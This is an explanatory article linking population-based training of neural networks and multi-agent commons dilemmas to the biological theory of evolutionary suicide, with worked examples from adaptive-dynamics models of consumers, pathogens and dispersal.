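# Collapse in populations of agents under selection and population-based training

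## What are population-based training and population collapse?

Population-based training (PBT) trains many neural networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Population collapse is an abrupt or lasting loss of the numbers, food supply, earnings or variety on which a population depends. PBT imitates natural selection, which can harm the population it acts on. Biologists use the term "evolutionary suicide" for cases where evolution by selection drives a viable population to extinction. Whether anything similar happens to AI agents depends on how the agents learn, how the copying works and which loss counts as a collapse.

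### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop between an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which responds to them. At each step the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent receives an observation of the new situation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

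The agent's target is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such an agent myopic. The choice of γ matters when taking less now leaves more for later.

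Training often proceeds in episodes. An episode ends after a fixed number of steps or when the environment enters an absorbing state, which it cannot leave and which gives no further reward. The environment then resets to a new starting state, while the policy carries over to the next episode.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so each agent's rewards depend on what the others do. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with three robots that collect apples on a grid. Every robot and every apple has a level, and robots can pick an apple only if the levels of the robots standing next to it add up to at least the apple's level. The robots act at the same time, their joint action changes the grid, and each receives its own reward. If every robot earns a point whenever anyone picks an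 apple, their interests coincide. If only the pickers earn points, each robot gains by reaching an apple before the others, but it still needs their help with apples whose level is higher than its own.

### The PBT loop

Hyperparameters are settings of a training run that the network does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin a run. One older method of choosing them is to try many settings in parallel and keep the best result, which uses much of the computing on poor settings. The other is to try a few at a time and learn from each result, which is slow. Both methods usually keep a setting fixed for the whole run or change it on a schedule set in advance, although the best learning rate early in training may be a poor one later.

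Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, joined the two approaches in one loop:

1. Train. Each member of the population has its own weights and its own settings, and learns for a while on its own by ordinary gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights.
2. Evaluate. The program scores each member. In the reinforcement-learning experiments the score came from the rewards of the last ten episodes.
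3. Exploit. Once a member has trained for long enough since its last change (between one and ten million steps in those experiments), the program ranks it against the rest. A member in the bottom 20% discards its own weights and settings and takes over those of a member drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Explore. The program alters the copied settings and leaves the copied weights as they are. It multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a new value from the original range.
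5. Continue. The member trains on from the copied weights with the altered settings, and the loop repeats until training ends and the program returns the best member.

The members do not wait for one another, because each needs only to read the others' current scores, weights and settings from a shared store. The score in step 2 can differ from the quantity that gradient descent improves in step 1. For a translation network, Jaderberg and colleagues used as the score a standard measure of translation quality that gradient descent usually cannot optimise directly. Whoever runs PBT therefore chooses separately what each member learns from and what decides which members the others copy.

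This example uses invented figures to show how one round works in a population of eight. A fifth of eight is 1.6, which rounds to two, so the bottom two members copy from the top two.

| Member | Learning rate | Score | What happens | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 62 | trains on | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.0004 | 48 | trains on | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.0020 | 31 | copies G, then multiplies by 1.2 | 0.00144 |
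| D | 0.0008 | 71 | trains on | 0.0008 |
| E | 0.0030 | 12 | copies D, then multiplies by 0.8 | 0.00064 |
| F | 0.0005 | 55 | trains on | 0.0005 |
| G | 0.0012 | 66 | trains on | 0.0012 |
| H | 0.0002 | 40 | trains on | 0.0002 |

The average score is 48.1 before the round and 59.9 right after the copying, before any further training, because C and E now have weights that score 66 and 71. The population still has eight members, but only six different sets of weights. D's and E's weights then diverge, since the two train with different learning rates and on different experience. If E is ahead of D at the next evaluation, E's learning rate has a better chance of spreading. If E has dropped to the bottom again, it copies another member and its altered learning rate disappears.

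The vocabulary comes from biology. Fitness is the score used to compare members, selection is the replacement of a low-fitness member with a copy of a fitter one, and mutation is the random change to the settings. The analogy is imperfect because a copy inherits everything its source has learned, unlike an animal's offspring, and always replaces an existing member, which keeps the population size fixed. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, connect PBT to the equations mathematical biologists use to describe selection and mutation, and one term in their version represents the deletion of the replaced member. They also replace the 20% cut-off with a sliding scale in which the chance that others copy a member is proportional to e^F, where F is its fitness, so one extra unit of fitness makes a member about 2.7 times as likely to be the source. In both versions,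 the weights change quickly through learning while the settings change slowly through selection. Selection in both is also short-sighted because it acts on present scores, which Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) try to correct in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*.

PBT works well for its intended purpose. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 40 networks with PBT and 40 with random settings that stayed fixed on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a collection of three-dimensional mazes and similar tasks. The best agent reached 106% of human performance on average with PBT and 93% without. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to populations of eight language models that learned by reinforcement to solve puzzles with checkable answers. This version is more cautious than the original. It changes only members in the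 bottom quarter, giving new settings to those moderately behind the best member and replacing only those far behind.

Their most telling comparison started from settings that looked plausible but were poor. Eight models trained independently improved at first, then degraded and never recovered, ending with an average accuracy of 40.9% on the test puzzles. Eight models trained with PBT ended at 76.4%, and selection without mutation reached 70.1%. Copying protected against collapse in this experiment because a failing run could restart from a healthy one.

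The eight models, however, worked on their puzzles separately, and a point for one did not lower another's score. Albrecht and colleagues use "population-based training" more widely, for methods that keep a population of policies for each role in a game, evaluate the policies by playing them with or against one another, and then modify the existing ones or add new ones. Copying the weights of better performers is one of the modifications they list. A policy's score then depends on which other policies it plays with or against, and it can score well at their expense.

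### A resource that many can use up

Common-pool resources, such as fisheries and forests, are the plainest case of gain at others' expense. Many people can draw on such a resource, but it shrinks as they do and regrows only if enough is left. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) restates the dilemma that the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. If all users restrain themselves, the resource lasts. But if one user holds back while the neighbours do not, that user forgoes the short-term benefit and the resource collapses anyway.

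An example with invented numbers shows how private and shared interest can conflict. Ten boats fish the same water. An extra tonne landed today earns its boat 1 and reduces the value of future catches by 3, a loss shared equally by all ten boats. The boat that lands it gains 1 and loses 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. If all ten boats land an extra tonne, each gains 1 and loses 3, so all are worse off than if they had held back, even though each boat's owner calculated the boat's own gain correctly. Economists reached the same result for real fisheries in the 1950s. They found that where access is open to all, fishing settles beyond the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, because each fisher counts only the costs of their own effort.

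Users do not always ruin a commons. Dietz and colleagues stress that the argument that ruin is inevitable assumes users care only about their own gain and cannot talk, build trust or make binding agreements. By 2002, three decades of field research had found commons that their users destroyed, commons that they managed well, and many in between.

Researchers build small simulations of the problem for artificial agents. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026), two agents on an eight-by-eight grid harvest from a tree with 16 apples, and apples are more likely to regrow when more of them remain. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a harsher game, in which the stock never declines as long as every player cooperates. If every player defects in a single round, even a full stock drops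 to zero and never grows back.

### Four things called collapse

"Collapse" is a loose word, and four different losses go by that name. They need different measurements, and one can happen without the others.

A population can collapse in the biological sense, with deaths exceeding births until no members are left. This kind of collapse is measured by counting members. In a standard PBT run, the count cannot change because a copy replaces every member removed.

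A population can also destroy a resource it shares, such as fish or simulated apples. The relevant measure is the remaining stock, and the loss is complete when the stock is at zero or too low to regrow, even if all the harvesters are still there. In a simulation with a fixed number of agents, they then have nothing to harvest until the episode ends. If the next episode begins with a full stock and the same policies, the resource is restored but the behaviour that depleted it is unchanged. Anyone reporting that a resource "collapsed" in training should therefore state whether this happened in one episode or in successive episodes.

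Total reward can fall to a low level and stay there. The usual measure is the sum of all players' payoffs over all rounds, which *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* uses as the welfare of the group. This sum can fall because a resource is exhausted, because agents obstruct one another, or because learning goes wrong for technical reasons, as it did in the independent runs of Xu and colleagues. A dip from which training recovers is not a collapse in this sense. Selection continues even when total reward is low, because PBT copies from the top fifth of the ranking however badly all the agents are doing.

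Finally, the members can become nearly identical, losing diversity in their weights, settings or behaviour. Jaderberg and colleagues drew the family trees of two of their populations and found that all the final agents in each descended from a single initial agent. Agents with a common ancestor can still differ because they keep training separately, but frequent copying tends to make them more alike. Xu and colleagues give this loss of diversity as a reason to replace members sparingly. It is the easiest of the four to overlook because total reward may still be high.

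The theory of evolutionary suicide describes extinction. For agents in training, the question is whether, and under what conditions, selection for individual success can lead a population to destroy a shared resource, get stuck at a low total reward or lose its diversity.

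## How can a mutation that helps its carrier destroy the whole population?

A mutation can destroy a population if it gives its carriers a bigger share of something everyone needs but, once common, leaves too little of it for anyone. The mutation keeps spreading because selection depends on how well carriers do relative to their neighbours under present conditions, not on how many individuals the population can support after the mutation has spread.

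In the theory of evolutionary suicide, unlike in PBT, a type spreads by leaving more offspring than its rivals, and the population can shrink to zero.

### Residents, mutants and invasion fitness

Adaptive dynamics is a mathematical theory of evolution in which rare mutants appear in a population and either die out or take over. The resident is the type that currently makes up the population. Its trait, s, is a number such as body size or the effort it puts into feeding. The residents settle at some density and keep the food supply and the number of competitors at certain levels. The mutant is a rare new type, with trait s′, that appears under these conditions.

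Invasion fitness, written r(s′; s), is a mutant's long-run growth rate while it is rare. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) use this definition for a prey species in *Evolutionary suicide of prey*. If r is positive, the mutant's numbers grow exponentially, and if r is negative, the mutant dies out. The definition requires rarity because a few mutants in a large population barely affect the food supply or crowding, so the residents alone determine the conditions the mutant faces. A mutant identical to the resident has an invasion fitness of zero, since a settled population neither grows nor shrinks.

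The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness at the resident's trait:

g(s) = ∂r(s′; s)/∂s′, evaluated at s′ = s

For a mutant whose trait is close to the resident's, r is approximately g(s)·(s′ − s). With a gradient of 0.6, a mutant whose trait is 0.1 higher grows at a rate of about 0.06, and one whose trait is 0.1 lower shrinks at the same rate. The sign of the gradient therefore gives the direction of evolution. As long as the gradient is not zero and mutations are small, a mutant that invades also replaces the resident.

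The environment then settles into a new state where the new resident's growth rate is again zero. The next mutant can spread only if it outcompetes this resident in that environment. After a hundred such replacements, the population's growth rate is still zero, but its environment may be much poorer than at the start.

### A resource and its consumers

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A resource with density N, such as a plant, feeds consumers with density C. The evolving trait s is harvest intensity, the rate at which a consumer takes the resource when a given amount is there. Two equations give the rates of change:

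dN/dt = N·(aN/(1+N) − d − d₂N) − sNC

dC/dt = C·(esN − m − m₂C)

In the first equation, aN/(1+N) is the resource's birth rate per head and d + d₂N is its death rate per head, which rises with crowding. The last term, sNC, is what the consumers take. In the second equation, consumers turn food into offspring with efficiency e and die at a rate of m + m₂C per head, which also rises with crowding. Parvinen and Dieckmann set a = 18, d = 1, d₂ = 8, e = 0.9, m = 0.1 and m₂ = 6. Densities and times are in arbitrary units.

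The resource's birth rate per head falls towards zero as the resource becomes rare. This gives it an Allee effect, in which a sparse population grows more slowly per head, as when individuals struggle to find mates. Without consumers, births balance deaths when 18N/(1+N) = 1 + 8N, which gives N = 1 or N = 0.125. The resource settles at 1 if it starts above 0.125 and dies out if it starts below. At N = 0.1, for instance, the birth rate per head is 1.64 and the death rate per head is 1.8.

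With consumers present, both equations must equal zero. The consumer equation gives

C = 0.15sN − 1/60

Putting this into the resource equation and collecting terms gives a quadratic in N:

AN² − (18 − A − B)N + B = 0, where A = 8 + 0.15s² and B = 1 − s/60

For s = 3, A is 9.35 and B is 0.95, so N = (7.7 ± 4.87)/18.7, which gives 0.672 and 0.151. At N = 0.672, C = 0.45 × 0.672 − 0.017 = 0.286. This equilibrium is stable, meaning the system returns to it after a small disturbance. The equilibrium at N = 0.151 is unstable, and even the smallest disturbance moves the system away from it. Extinction of both species is also stable, so a large enough disturbance can wipe out both species at any harvest intensity.

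The same calculation gives the equilibria for other harvest intensities. The last column shows how fast a rare mutant grows if its harvest intensity is 0.1 above the residents'.

| Harvest intensity s | Resource N (stable) | Consumers C (stable) | Resource N (unstable) | Mutant's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.963 | 0.128 | 0.125 | 0.087 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.238 | 0.133 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.286 | 0.151 | 0.061 |
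| 3.5 | 0.564 | 0.280 | 0.170 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.434 | 0.244 | 0.207 | 0.039 |
| 4.2 | 0.362 | 0.212 | 0.241 | 0.033 |
| 4.283 | 0.294 | 0.172 | 0.294 | 0.026 |
| 5 | none | none | none | – |

When harvesting intensity is low, raising it supports more consumers because they leave less food unused. Consumer numbers peak near s = 3.1. Further increases shrink the resource so much that fewer consumers can live on it.

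### Why restraint never pays

A rare mutant with harvest intensity s′ eats the resource at the density the residents have left and suffers the crowding they cause. Its invasion fitness is

r(s′; s) = 0.9s′N − 0.1 − 6C

The residents' own growth rate, 0.9sN − 0.1 − 6C, is zero at equilibrium. Subtracting it leaves

r(s′; s) = 0.9N·(s′ − s)

The selection gradient is therefore 0.9N, which is positive whenever any resource is left. Among residents with s = 3, a mutant with s′ = 3.1 grows at 0.9 × 0.672 × 0.1 = 0.06 per unit of time and doubles in about 11 units. If these mutants start as one consumer in a thousand, they make up half the population after roughly 115 units. Once they have replaced the residents, the resource has dropped from 0.672 to 0.652, and a mutant with s′ = 3.2 can then invade.

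The selection gradient is 0.9N on both sides of the population's peak at s = 3.1. It weakens as the resource shrinks, from 0.61 at s = 3 to 0.39 at s = 4, but it never reverses.

A mutant that consumes less than the residents can decline even when the residents are overconsuming. Among residents with s = 4, a mutant with s′ = 3.1 has a growth rate of 0.9 × 0.434 × (−0.9) = −0.35, so its numbers halve about every two units of time. A population made up entirely of such mutants would have 50% more resource and 17% more consumers than the resident population. But a few mutants cannot create those conditions, because any consumer can eat the food they leave. In a large population, almost all of that food goes to the residents, while only the mutants lose offspring by eating less.

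In the earlier example, each of the ten fishing boats still bore a tenth of the damage it did. Here there are so many consumers that each bears almost none of the damage it does.

Starting with a restrained majority would not help either. Both types face the same crowding and the same basic death rate, so the greedier type's growth rate is higher by 0.9N·(s′ − s), whatever its share of the consumers.

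This result depends on the model's assumption that a consumer can harvest harder without using extra energy or exposing itself to extra danger. If harvesting harder had such drawbacks, the gradient could fall to zero at some intermediate intensity and evolution could stop there. Parvinen and Dieckmann name these drawbacks among the simplest natural safeguards. The example therefore shows that selection can drive a viable population to extinction, but not how often real traits lack such drawbacks.

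Selection can also push a trait in only one direction when the harmful change is a failure to contribute. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* (2020), soil microbes release enzymes that break down dead matter into food that their neighbours can absorb too. A mutant that puts less into enzymes has more left for its own growth, while the residents' enzymes still supply the food around it. In a large, isolated population, selection favours lower enzyme production whatever the current level, so production falls to the threshold at which the population dies out.

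### Where the equilibrium disappears

As harvest intensity rises, the stable and unstable equilibria in the table move towards each other. At s = 3 the resource densities are 0.672 and 0.151, and at s = 4.2 they are 0.362 and 0.241. They meet when the quadratic has only one solution, which happens when

√(8 + 0.15s²) + √(1 − s/60) = √18

The solution is s = 4.283, with the resource at 0.294 and the consumers at 0.172. For any higher intensity, the left side exceeds √18 and the quadratic has no solution. The two equilibria meet at s = 4.283 and vanish above it, which is called a fold bifurcation. For this population, the fold is also the extinction boundary, the trait value beyond which the population cannot persist.

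To see why the population collapses when the two equilibria meet, suppose that consumers adjust at once to the amount of resource available. At s = 4 and a resource density of 0.5, the resource shrinks at a rate of 0.13 per head. At 0.3, it grows at 0.10 per head because fewer consumers are eating it. Both changes bring the density back towards the stable equilibrium at 0.434. At 0.15, however, the Allee effect has cut births so far that the resource shrinks at 0.15 per head, even though there are still fewer consumers. Below the unstable equilibrium at 0.207, the resource declines instead of recovering.

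The resource can therefore recover only between the two equilibria, and that range narrows as s rises until it disappears at the fold. By the same calculation, when s = 5 the resource shrinks at every density, at a rate of at least 0.25 per head. It eventually falls to zero, and the consumers starve.

Evolution moves the population past this point just as it moved it from 3 to 3.1. In steps of 0.1, the thirteenth successful mutant after s = 3 has an intensity of 4.3. A population of only these mutants could not survive. But they appear among residents with s = 4.2, who keep the resource at 0.362, and at that level the mutants grow at a rate of 0.033. As they spread, the average harvest intensity rises. It passes 4.283 when they make up about 83% of the consumers, and the population then has no equilibrium. The mutants' share keeps rising even while both types are dying out, because they still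 get more food than the residents.

*Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity* (Dieckmann and Ferrière, 2004) describes this last step in general terms, with mutants that are viable only while the residents are plentiful. These mutants can invade near the boundary, and they cause their own extinction by displacing the residents.

The population is still large when it collapses. Just before the fold, consumers are at about 60% of their peak numbers. The resource is at 29% of its undisturbed density, more than twice the density of 0.125 at which it would die out even without consumers, so it could still recover if the consumers were removed. An observer therefore could not rely on the species becoming very rare as a warning. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg makes the same point about evolutionary suicide generally and attributes gradual extinction to a different mechanism.

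"Sudden" here refers to evolutionary time. A very small change in the trait separates a population that lasts indefinitely from one that is bound to disappear, but the disappearance takes many births and deaths. There is also some warning, because the equilibrium resource level falls more and more steeply as s approaches the fold. Raising s from 3 to 3.5 lowers that level by 0.108, and raising s by another 0.083, to the fold, lowers it by a further 0.068.

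A fold is a common way for evolutionary suicide to happen in models, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* (2019). Parvinen and Dieckmann find another way, in which the same selection for harder harvesting ends in extinction after the populations begin to oscillate. This happens if crowding does not kill consumers directly (m₂ = 0).

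### From Haldane's remark to a theory

Darwin wrote in 1859 that natural selection would never produce anything harmful to its bearer. In *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), the geneticist Haldane argued that selection does not always make organisms fitter in their struggle with the environment. He accepted that it does so in rare and scattered species, whose members mostly contend with other species and the weather. But once a species becomes dense, he argued, its members compete with one another, and the results may help the individual while being "ultimately disastrous for the species".

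Haldane's examples included extinct animals with enormous horns and spines, some of which might have died out because of them. He admitted that such cases are uncertain, and a large fossil horn is weak evidence of what killed its owner. His argument about pollen is better founded. A flower usually receives far more pollen grains than it has ovules, so the grains compete to fertilise them. A gene that makes pollen tubes grow much faster will spread through the species even if it moderately harms the adult plant.

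Dieckmann and Ferrière illustrate Haldane's reasoning with trees. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, and eventually all the trees put more of their resources into wood and less into seeds. This verbal argument did not explain when such losses lead to extinction and when they only leave a smaller population.

The ecologists Matsuda and Abrams published two mathematical models in 1994. In one, larger animals win contests against smaller ones, but the habitat supports fewer of them. If winning matters enough and the drawbacks of size are small enough, body size increases without limit and the population keeps shrinking. Matsuda and Abrams called this "runaway evolution to self-extinction", although the population in the equations approaches zero without reaching it, so the last few animals would have to die by chance. Dieckmann and Ferrière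 classify this as evolutionary deterioration and reserve "suicide" for cases like the consumers above, where the population reaches zero in the equations themselves.

The other 1994 model does contain a fold, and Vitale and Kisdi explain how selection drives the population to it by making prey forage less rather than more. Prey that forage more have more young but run a greater risk of meeting a predator. When predators are dangerous enough, a mutant that forages a little less gains more in safety than it loses in births. As the whole species becomes less active, predators catch less and spend less time handling prey, so more of them are free to search. Each hour of foraging then becomes more dangerous, which favours still less foraging. Births fall, the prey become scarcer, and scarcity raises the danger again, until the population crosses the fold and crashes.

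The mutant in this model is in the same position as the mutant consumer. Its own foraging determines how many young it has and how often it is exposed to predators, but the residents determine how many predators are searching. The model also requires that predator numbers not depend on this prey, for example because the predators mainly eat something else. If they ate only the evolving prey, they would decline along with it, and Matsuda and Abrams showed that the fold then disappears.

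The name "evolutionary suicide" came a few years later. In *Evolutionary Suicide and Evolution of Dispersal in Structured Metapopulations*, Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2000) cite work by the ecologist Régis Ferrière from 1999 and 2000 for the concept and thank Ferrière for sharing ideas about it. Some later authors prefer "Darwinian extinction". Gyllenberg and colleagues suggested that their model and Ferrière's might be the first in which selection draws a population to an extinction boundary, but they were comparing them with the body-size model. According to Vitale and Kisdi, the prey model had already shown this in 1994.

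Gyllenberg and colleagues modelled animals that move between patches of habitat, using the same resource growth function and values (18, 1 and 8) as the consumer example. They also began the search for general rules about which boundaries selection can cross. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) took that search further.

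## When does natural selection push a population past the point of extinction?

Selection pushes a population past the point of extinction when an extinction boundary exists and the selection gradient at that boundary points across it, so that mutants from the lethal side can still invade.

### A boundary and a push across it

A model of body size by Gyllenberg and Parvinen shows why both conditions matter. Larger animals suffer less from competition with smaller ones, but beyond a certain size they have fewer young. The population also has an Allee effect. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the equations. With residents of size s at density N, the growth rate per head and the selection gradient are

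growth rate = b(s)·N/(1+N) − d − aN

g(s) = N·(b′(s)/(1+N) + c)

Here b(s) is the birth rate at size s without the Allee effect, b′(s) is its slope, d is the basic death rate and aN is the extra death rate from competition. The constant c measures how much a slightly larger body reduces the competition an individual faces.

With the invented values b(s) = 8 − s², d = 1 and a = 1, births balance deaths when N + 1/N = 6 − s². At s = 0, this equation has a stable solution at N = 5.83 and an unstable one at N = 0.17. The two solutions meet in a fold bifurcation at N = 1 when s = 2, which is therefore the extinction boundary for any value of c.

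Whether selection pushes the population past the extinction boundary depends on c. The gradient at the boundary is c − 2. With c = 3, the gradient is positive at every size from 0 to 2, so size increases until the population crosses the boundary and dies out. With c = 1, the boundary is the same, but the gradient falls to zero at a size of about 1.76, where the density is still 2.5. Size stops increasing there because a larger mutant loses more in births than it gains in contests.

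The direction of selection matters in the same way in the model of prey that evolve to forage less. Vitale and Kisdi proved that the prey in that model can never drive themselves extinct by evolving to forage more.

### Why the loss has to be sudden

Gyllenberg and colleagues proved, for animals living in scattered patches, that evolutionary suicide, in which selection drives a population extinct, requires a discontinuous transition to extinction. This means the equilibrium population must drop to zero from some positive level as the trait changes. If it shrinks smoothly to zero instead, selection pushes the trait away from the extinction boundary. Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended the result to many other population models and worked out which further conditions at the boundary make evolutionary suicide certain.

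If a population's numbers shrink smoothly to zero at the boundary, then close to the boundary hardly any residents are left to eat the food or crowd the habitat. A rare mutant there grows at almost the rate it would in an empty habitat. Types beyond the boundary are those that cannot grow in an empty habitat, so they cannot invade, but types from further inside the viable range can.

Dieckmann and Ferrière give a short derivation. Near a smooth boundary at trait value s_c, the population follows

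dN/dt = r·N·(s − s_c − N/K)

where r and K are positive constants. The residents settle at N = K·(s − s_c), which falls to zero at the boundary. A rare mutant s′ grows at the rate r·(s′ − s_c − N/K), and putting in the residents' density leaves

r(s′; s) = r·(s′ − s)

With r = 1, K = 1,000 and an extinction boundary at s = 0, residents with s = 0.1 number 100. A mutant with s = 0.05, closer to the boundary, declines at a rate of 0.05, and one with s = −0.05, beyond the boundary, declines at 0.15. A mutant with s = 0.2 grows at 0.1 and eventually doubles the population. Selection moves this population away from extinction because, near the boundary, the types that do best against the residents also do best alone.

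At a sudden boundary, selection can favor mutants with a trait that would drive the population extinct, as it did for the consumers. In the body-size example, the density is still 1 when the population reaches s = 2, so slightly larger mutants find as many partners as the residents do and lose fewer contests.

The theorem rules out evolutionary suicide where population size declines smoothly to zero. A sudden drop does not guarantee extinction, as the case with c = 1 shows, so predicting the outcome in such cases requires calculating the selection gradient.

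### Diseases that outlast the theorem

The proof assumes that a mutant's invasion fitness still has a definite value once the residents are gone. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found that this assumption fails for some diseases, which can evolve to extinction through a smooth decline.

The evolving population is the pathogen, and its trait is virulence, v, the extra death rate it causes in infected hosts. More virulent strains also spread faster. The invasion fitness of a new strain is

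r(v′; v) = β(v′)·x − μ − v′

where β is the transmission rate, x is the fraction of hosts that are healthy and μ is the hosts' ordinary death rate. The crucial assumption is that each host meets a fixed number of others per unit of time, however many hosts there are. New infections then depend on the fraction of hosts that are healthy, not on their number. This is a reasonable approximation for sexually transmitted diseases, since animals seek out mates even when mates are scarce, and for diseases of herds, which stay bunched together as they shrink.

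In one of Boldin and Kisdi's examples, β(v) = 10v/(1 + 0.1v), the ordinary death rate is 0.5·e^(0.01N) at host density N, and infection cuts a host's birth rate by 30%. They report a critical virulence of 1.18, above which the hosts die out and the pathogen with them. Fixed birth rates of 2 for healthy hosts and 1.4 for infected ones reproduce this threshold and give the following equilibria.

| Virulence v | Host density N | Share of hosts infected | Selection gradient |
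|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 124 | 30% | 5.56 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 62% | 2.47 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 77% | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 34 | 81% | 0.54 |
| 1.1 | 17 | 83% | 0.38 |
| 1.18 | about 0 | 84% | 0.28 |

The host density falls smoothly from 139 without the disease to zero at the threshold, yet the gradient stays positive throughout. As the hosts disappear, the healthy share approaches 16%, not the 100% of an uninfected population. An infected host in a dwindling population still meets as many healthy hosts as it would in a large population with the same share infected, so scarcity of hosts never removes the advantage of a strain that spreads faster. When no hosts remain, the healthy share is zero divided by zero, and invasion fitness is undefined.

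Pathogens can also kill off their hosts by becoming milder. In another of Boldin and Kisdi's examples, selection lowers the virulence of a very harmful strain because hosts with milder infections live longer and infect more others. The infected share of the population rises, births fall, and the hosts die out when virulence drops below 6. Strains that start out mild instead evolve to a virulence near 1, and the hosts survive. Boldin and Kisdi consider the extinction case relevant to pathogens that have just jumped to a new species, since these may start out highly virulent.

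How far the exception applies depends on how often hosts are assumed to meet when they are rare. If contacts fall to zero as the number of hosts does, the pathogen can no longer eliminate the hosts in the equations unless the hosts have an Allee effect. Evolution could still reduce the hosts to a few individuals, which could then die out by chance.

### Extinction under optimising selection

Selection is optimising when it always increases the same function of the trait, whichever type is resident. Parvinen and Dieckmann found that such selection can cause extinction through cycles or chaos, even though the winner is the best type by a fixed standard. Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved that it cannot cause extinction through the meeting of two equilibria.

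Their consumer-resource model becomes a case of optimising selection if crowding no longer kills consumers. A consumer population with harvest intensity s then stays constant at only one resource density, 1/(9s), so the stable equilibrium has no second equilibrium with consumers to merge with. Oscillations begin at s = 0.222, where the equilibrium becomes unstable, and grow quickly as selection raises s further. At about s = 0.2238 they push the resource below the minimum density from which it can recover, and at s = 0.224 every starting point leads to extinction.

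The other example needs only one species and one line of mathematics. It modifies the Ricker model, a standard description of populations that reproduce once per generation:

N_next = s·N²·e^(−N)

Each individual leaves s·N·e^(−N) offspring. The factor N reduces reproduction when mates are scarce, and the factor e^(−N) reduces it when the population is crowded. The evolving trait s multiplies both. A mutant with s = 20 leaves 20/19 times as many offspring as a resident with s = 19, whatever the population density or the mutant's share of the population, so selection always raises s.

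As s increases, the population fluctuates more, at first in regular cycles and then chaotically. The largest possible generation follows a density of 2. With s = 19, that generation has a density of 10.29, and crowding reduces the next to 0.069. The population can recover from this because it dies out only below a density of 0.056. With s = 20, the largest generation has a density of 10.83 and the next has 0.047. This is below the recovery threshold of 0.053, so the population shrinks in every later generation. Parvinen and Dieckmann put the boundary between recovery and extinction at s ≈ 19.63.

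Individual and common interests conflict in an extreme way here. The relative success of any two types is the same in all circumstances, so no type gains by exploiting another. But the type that reproduces better causes larger crashes. Removing competition that depends on who the neighbours are is therefore not enough to make selection safe.

### Extinction through other species

A population can also disappear because its own evolution lets a competitor invade. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator whose young eat the same food as a smaller species, the consumer. Adult predators eat this food too, but also hunt the consumer. In the model, the better the young are at eating the shared food, the worse the adults are at hunting.

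Established predators keep consumers out altogether. Hunting ability then brings no benefit, so selection reduces it in favour of better-fed young. Once hunting ability is almost gone, any consumers that arrive can establish themselves. They reduce the shared food below what the predators need to survive, and the predators die out. The predators cannot return, because the community with consumers alone is stable. Counting only the predators before the invasion would not have revealed the danger, because their numbers were still healthy.

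In other models, a species goes extinct because another species evolves. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a predator that can catch its prey only if its feeding apparatus roughly matches the prey's body size. Selection on the prey favours sizes that the predator handles badly. If the prey's size changes enough, the predator can no longer feed itself and dies out. The predator may decline gradually, since the theorem restricts only what a population's own evolution can do to it. Gradual decline also makes rescue by evolution less likely, because fewer predators produce fewer mutants, including those that could catch prey of the new size.

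### Evolutionary trapping

Selection can hold a population's trait in place while its environment changes for the worse, which Dieckmann and Ferrière call evolutionary trapping. In its simplest form, selection keeps the trait at a resting point until environmental change moves the extinction boundary to that point. A more complex form has two resting points, and only the one the population doesn't occupy will remain safe. The population cannot evolve to the safe point by small steps, because every type in between does worse than the residents. Only a mutation large enough to cross the gap would save it.

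Environmental change can also make a previously harmless selection pressure drive a population extinct. In the patch model of Gyllenberg and colleagues, animals can move between patches but may die on the way. Catastrophes wipe out local populations, especially small ones, and migrants refill the empty patches. When 5% of migrants die, dispersal evolves to a stable intermediate rate. When 11% die, this stable rate still exists, but populations that start below a lower threshold rate evolve towards extinction instead. At 12%, the stable rate and the threshold have merged and disappeared, so selection reduces dispersal from any starting value until too few migrants are left to refill the patches.

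An abrupt change can have the same effect without removing the resting point if it leaves the population on the wrong side of the tipping point. The population is still viable at that moment and may look healthy, but selection then carries it towards the boundary.

Improving conditions can drive a population extinct, just as worsening ones can. If local populations have an Allee effect and catastrophes become rarer, nearly all patches are full, so migrants gain little by moving. Selection then lowers dispersal so far that patches emptied by the remaining catastrophes are not recolonized, and eventually all the patches are lost.

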